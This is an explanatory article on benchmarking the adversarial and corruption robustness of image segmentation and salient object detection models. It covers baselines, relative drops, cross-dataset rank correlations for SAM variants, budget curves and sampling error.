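The empty map is one image-blind baseline. *Salient Object Detection* (2015), a comparison of 41 models, includes another called the "Average Annotation Map", which is the average of the true masks. It measures how well a model could score just by knowing where objects tend to be in the frame. It works better for the F-measure than for MAE. At a pixel that is salient in 30% of the images, predicting 0.3 gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while predicting 0, as the empty map does, gives 0.30.

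Neither baseline uses the image, so no perturbation can change its score. Both are therefore perfectly robust by any measure based on the drop from clean performance.

### Absolute scores, absolute drops and relative drops

Take two invented models on the same dataset:

| Model | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 40% |
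| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Model 1 has the higher score under attack and the smaller relative drop, but model 2 has the smaller absolute drop. If model 2 had scored 35 points under attack instead of 25, its relative drop would be 30%, and it would be more robust than model 1 by both relative and absolute drop. Model 1 would still produce better masks under attack.

Absolute and relative drops in IoU can rank real models differently. In the box-prompt benchmark of Moskalenko and colleagues, the worst box found for breast ultrasound images lowers the IoU of the largest RobustSAM from 29.35 to 19.71, and that of SAM with a ViT-L backbone from 75.39 to 58.99. RobustSAM has the smaller absolute drop (9.6 points against 16.4) but the larger relative drop (33% against 22%), and its masks are poor even with a tight box.

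Someone choosing a model for a known dataset should mostly care about the attacked score. Comparing datasets requires some correction for the clean score, and the relative drop is the simplest one. (Dividing by a reference model's loss, as some corruption benchmarks do, is another.) However, the relative drop assumes that a useless model scores zero. When it scores b instead, a better measure is the share of the useful performance that remains:

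$$\frac{s_{attacked} - b}{s_{clean} - b}$$

On Pascal VOC, labelling everything as background gives a pixel accuracy of 74%. A model that falls from 93% to 78% has a relative drop of only 16%, but it keeps just 4 of its 19 points above that baseline, or 21%.

### ADE20K against Cityscapes

SemSegBench offers the broadest comparison of segmentation robustness between two datasets. Its list of models contains 22 combinations of architecture and backbone with trained versions for both ADE20K and Cityscapes. The paper plots each model's score on one dataset against its score on the other, and describes the results without giving coefficients:

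| Score | Relationship between ADE20K and Cityscapes |
| --- | --- |
| Clean mIoU | High correlation, no outliers |
| Lowest mIoU under L2 attacks | Weak correlation |
| Lowest mIoU under corruptions | Weak positive correlation |
| Lowest mIoU under L-infinity attacks | Scores too close to zero to tell |

The paper concludes from this that later work need not spend compute on exhaustive studies across datasets, "especially for i.i.d. performance" (performance on clean images). That advice is sound for clean images, but the paper's own results are evidence against applying it to robustness.

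A correlation r can be turned into the chance that two randomly chosen models have the same order on both datasets. For normally distributed scores, it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Two models keep their order 86% of the time when r = 0.9, but 60% of the time when r = 0.3, a plausible value for a "weak" correlation. The second figure is close to the 50% expected by chance. With 22 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about −0.14 to 0.64.

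The true relationship may be stronger than these plots suggest. If the paper's conflicting captions about the L2 budget (8/255 for ADE20K, 64 for Cityscapes) are both right, the comparison mixes two very different attacks. The corruption score is a minimum over fifteen corruptions, so it may come from snow on one dataset and from noise on the other. Comparing mean scores, or scores on one corruption at a time, would avoid this mismatch. Still, the possibility of a stronger correlation doesn't justify testing on only one dataset.

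### Floor effects and curves over several budgets

When nearly every model scores close to zero, small differences between scores are weak evidence about robustness. In SemSegBench, for example, Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the other models under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. But under 40 steps at only 2/255 on ADE20K, a small SegFormer kept an mIoU of 3.8 and Mask2Former 0.35. A model's worst-case score can't improve with a larger perturbation budget, and the paper concluded that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack. Even 3.8 is close to zero, though, so a still smaller budget would give a clearer comparison.

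A test can also be too mild. *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (2020) tested four salient object detectors with uniform random noise of up to 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. These are their F-measures:

| Largest change | PoolNet | EGNet | BASNet | U²-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.832 | 0.898 | 0.892 |
| 16 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| 32 | 0.805 | 0.779 | 0.864 | 0.853 |

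At noise level 8, no detector loses more than about 0.002, so they would all appear equally robust to noise in a benchmark that went no higher. At level 32, the losses range from 0.035 for BASNet to 0.055 for EGNet.

The remedy for both problems is to report scores at several budgets. Here is an invented example for two segmentation models under attack, with budgets in grey levels:

| Budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
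| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 76 | 60 | 38 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 72 | 65 | 52 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Both models score zero at a budget of 8 grey levels, but model 2 scores twice as high as model 1 at a budget of 1. A benchmark that needs a single number can report the budget at which each model falls to half its clean score, which is 0.5 for model 1 and, by linear interpolation, about 0.86 for model 2. This number is in grey levels, so it is less sensitive to a dataset's clean scores than mIoU at one fixed budget. It still depends on attack strength and on image and object sizes.

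The same budgets should be used on every dataset, with enough small ones to catch the weakest models before they reach zero.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of photographs, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. If the scores of single images have a standard deviation σ, the 95% interval for the average of n images is about ±1.96σ/√n. For σ = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, that gives:

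| Test set | Images | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImgSal | 70 | ±0.059 |
| PASCAL-S | 255 | ±0.031 |
| FT or the DUTS selection | 300 | ±0.028 |

The first three columns of a results table can therefore look precise to three decimals when the second is already uncertain. The errors in a model's ImgSal and FT scores combine to ±0.065 for the difference between them, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.

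Treating ImgSal's 840 files as independent images would give an interval of ±0.017, which is too narrow because the files are twelve perturbed versions of each of 70 photographs. Pooled mIoU isn't an average over images, so its interval is usually calculated with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of the test images with replacement and recomputes the score for each.

Comparisons between models on the same photographs are sharper, because a hard photograph usually lowers both scores. Suppose two models score as follows on four images:

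| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31, but that of the differences is only 0.008. Real scores don't agree this well. If the two models' per-image scores have a correlation ρ, the differences have a standard deviation of

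$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If per-image scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 and the two models' scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation of their per-image difference is 0.158. On 70 images, this gives a paired 95% interval of ±0.037 for the mean difference between the models, compared with ±0.083 if each model were tested on its own random sample. Clean and attacked scores can also be paired, since they come from the same scenes.

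Two datasets contain different photographs, so their scores can't be paired directly, but one model's lead over another can be compared across them. Suppose model 1 leads by 0.05 on FT and by 0.02 on ImgSal. With the same σ and ρ, the 95% interval for the change in its lead is about ±0.041. The change of 0.03 is within that range, so the results are no evidence that the lead depends on the dataset.

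### Are field photographs harder?

Olague and colleagues argue that academic saliency databases have "optimal size and exposure conditions" that hide how attacks affect visual attention in practice. Their snowy plover photographs are meant to correct this. They claim both that field photographs are harder even without an attack and that models lose more performance on them under attack.

Camouflage, distance and partly hidden birds make the first part plausible. But some features of the collection could make detection easier. The group used a 200–500 mm telephoto lens, which tends to blur the background behind a bird. Every photograph also shows the same species, so a detector trained on the plovers can learn what a plover looks like, whereas one trained on FT or DUTS must handle many kinds of object.

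The second part needs clean and attacked scores for each database, and the dataset article gives neither. In the companion study, Olague and colleagues conclude that only brain programming withstands the attacks, but this is a conclusion about methods and would be compatible with larger losses on the plovers, on the standard photographs or on neither. A fair test would report the clean score, the attacked score and an image-blind baseline on FT, PASCAL-S, ImgSal, DUTS and the plovers, using the same trained weights throughout. If the plover test set has about 75 images, its averages would be uncertain by about ±0.057.

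*WXSOD* (2025) comes closer to such a design for weather. It contains 14,945 photographs with weather effects and masks, and has one test set with synthetic weather and another with real weather. Researchers can train a detector on its training images and test it on both sets without retraining. The two test sets show different scenes, so a lower score on the real one could come from harder objects. Checking whether detectors rank in the same order on both sets is more informative.

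### Rankings with the same weights on every dataset

Promptable segmentation models don't need retraining for each dataset, which removes the largest confound in the comparison of ADE20K with Cityscapes. Moskalenko and colleagues ran the same 15 models on everyday and medical images. For SAM with its largest backbone, the IoU results are:

| Dataset | Tight box | Worst box found | Relative drop |
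| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 87.48 | 74.72 | 15% |
| Pascal VOC | 88.46 | 74.85 | 15% |
| ADE20K | 77.97 | 49.24 | 37% |
| BUID (breast ultrasound) | 75.28 | 58.86 | 22% |

With a tight box, the ultrasound images are slightly harder to segment than ADE20K, but the attack reduces performance on them much less. A dataset's difficulty evidently doesn't determine how much performance a model loses under attack. This is also a reason to keep the two parts of the plover claim separate.

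The published scores also show how stable the model rankings are. The next table gives Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. It leaves out the three RobustSAM models because their very low scores would make every pair of rankings look more alike.

| Pair of datasets | Ranking with tight boxes | Ranking with worst boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO and Pascal VOC | 0.57 | 0.90 |
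| COCO and ADE20K | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| COCO and BUID | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Pascal VOC and ADE20K | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Pascal VOC and BUID | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| ADE20K and BUID | −0.19 | 0.74 |

Robustness rankings carry over fairly well between datasets, even to ultrasound, while rankings by ordinary performance hardly do, which is the reverse of what SemSegBench found. This is probably because the models differ more in robustness than in ordinary performance. On COCO, the twelve models are within 2.6 points of each other with tight boxes, so tiny differences decide their order, but they are up to 24 points apart on the worst boxes.

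Much of the stability comes from the four SAM 2.1 models, which take the last four places on COCO, Pascal VOC and BUID, and four of the last five on ADE20K. The top of the ranking varies more. SAM-HQ with its largest backbone comes first on COCO and Pascal VOC but fourth on the other two, and MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, comes first on ADE20K but seventh on Pascal VOC and BUID. One dataset would have been enough to show that SAM 2.1 is sensitive to badly drawn boxes, but not to pick the most robust model. These rankings are for changes to the prompt, and rankings under attacks on the image might be more or less stable.

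Model rankings can also differ between medical datasets. In the user study, Moskalenko and colleagues tested three specialised medical models with boxes that people drew, and the order of two of them reversed between datasets. On the ultrasound dataset BUID, MedSAM had an IoU of 63.37 and SAM-Med2D 41.55. On a set of heart scans named ACDC (unrelated to the driving dataset), MedSAM had 40.25 and SAM-Med2D 73.89. The study used 50 images from each dataset, which gives an interval of about ±7 points per score if the standard deviation is again 0.25. The reversal is much too large to be sampling error, so a result on ultrasound can't replace a test on heart scans.
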